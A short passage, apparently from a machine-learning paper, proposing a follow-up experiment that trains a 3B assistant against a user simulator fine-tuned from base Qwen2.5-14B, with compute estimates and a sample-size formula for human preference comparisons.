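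To settle the question, researchers could add a simulator to the original experiment by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-14B on the same 268,636 conversations. They would tune the learning rate separately for each starting checkpoint, then train the same 3B assistant against each simulator, once with real first messages and once with first messages written by the simulator. The second condition matters because a base checkpoint's advantage in style may be greatest when the simulator writes the first message.

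The trial would need a manageable amount of compute. Fine-tuning a 14B simulator takes about 120 GPU-hours, and training an assistant against it takes about 600. Three complete runs from each starting checkpoint, with real first messages, would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 11,000 for all the assistant training in the original study. The second condition would add about 3,600.

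People would then compare the two assistants directly. In the original trial, about 94 people per pair gave a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate $\delta$ points above 50, the number of participants needed is roughly

$$n \approx 94\left(\frac{2.8 \times 1.96}{\delta}\right)^2$$

That is about 115 people if the true win rate is 55 percent and 315 if it is 53 percent. At $10 per participant, as in the original trial, payments for the larger version would total about $3,150.
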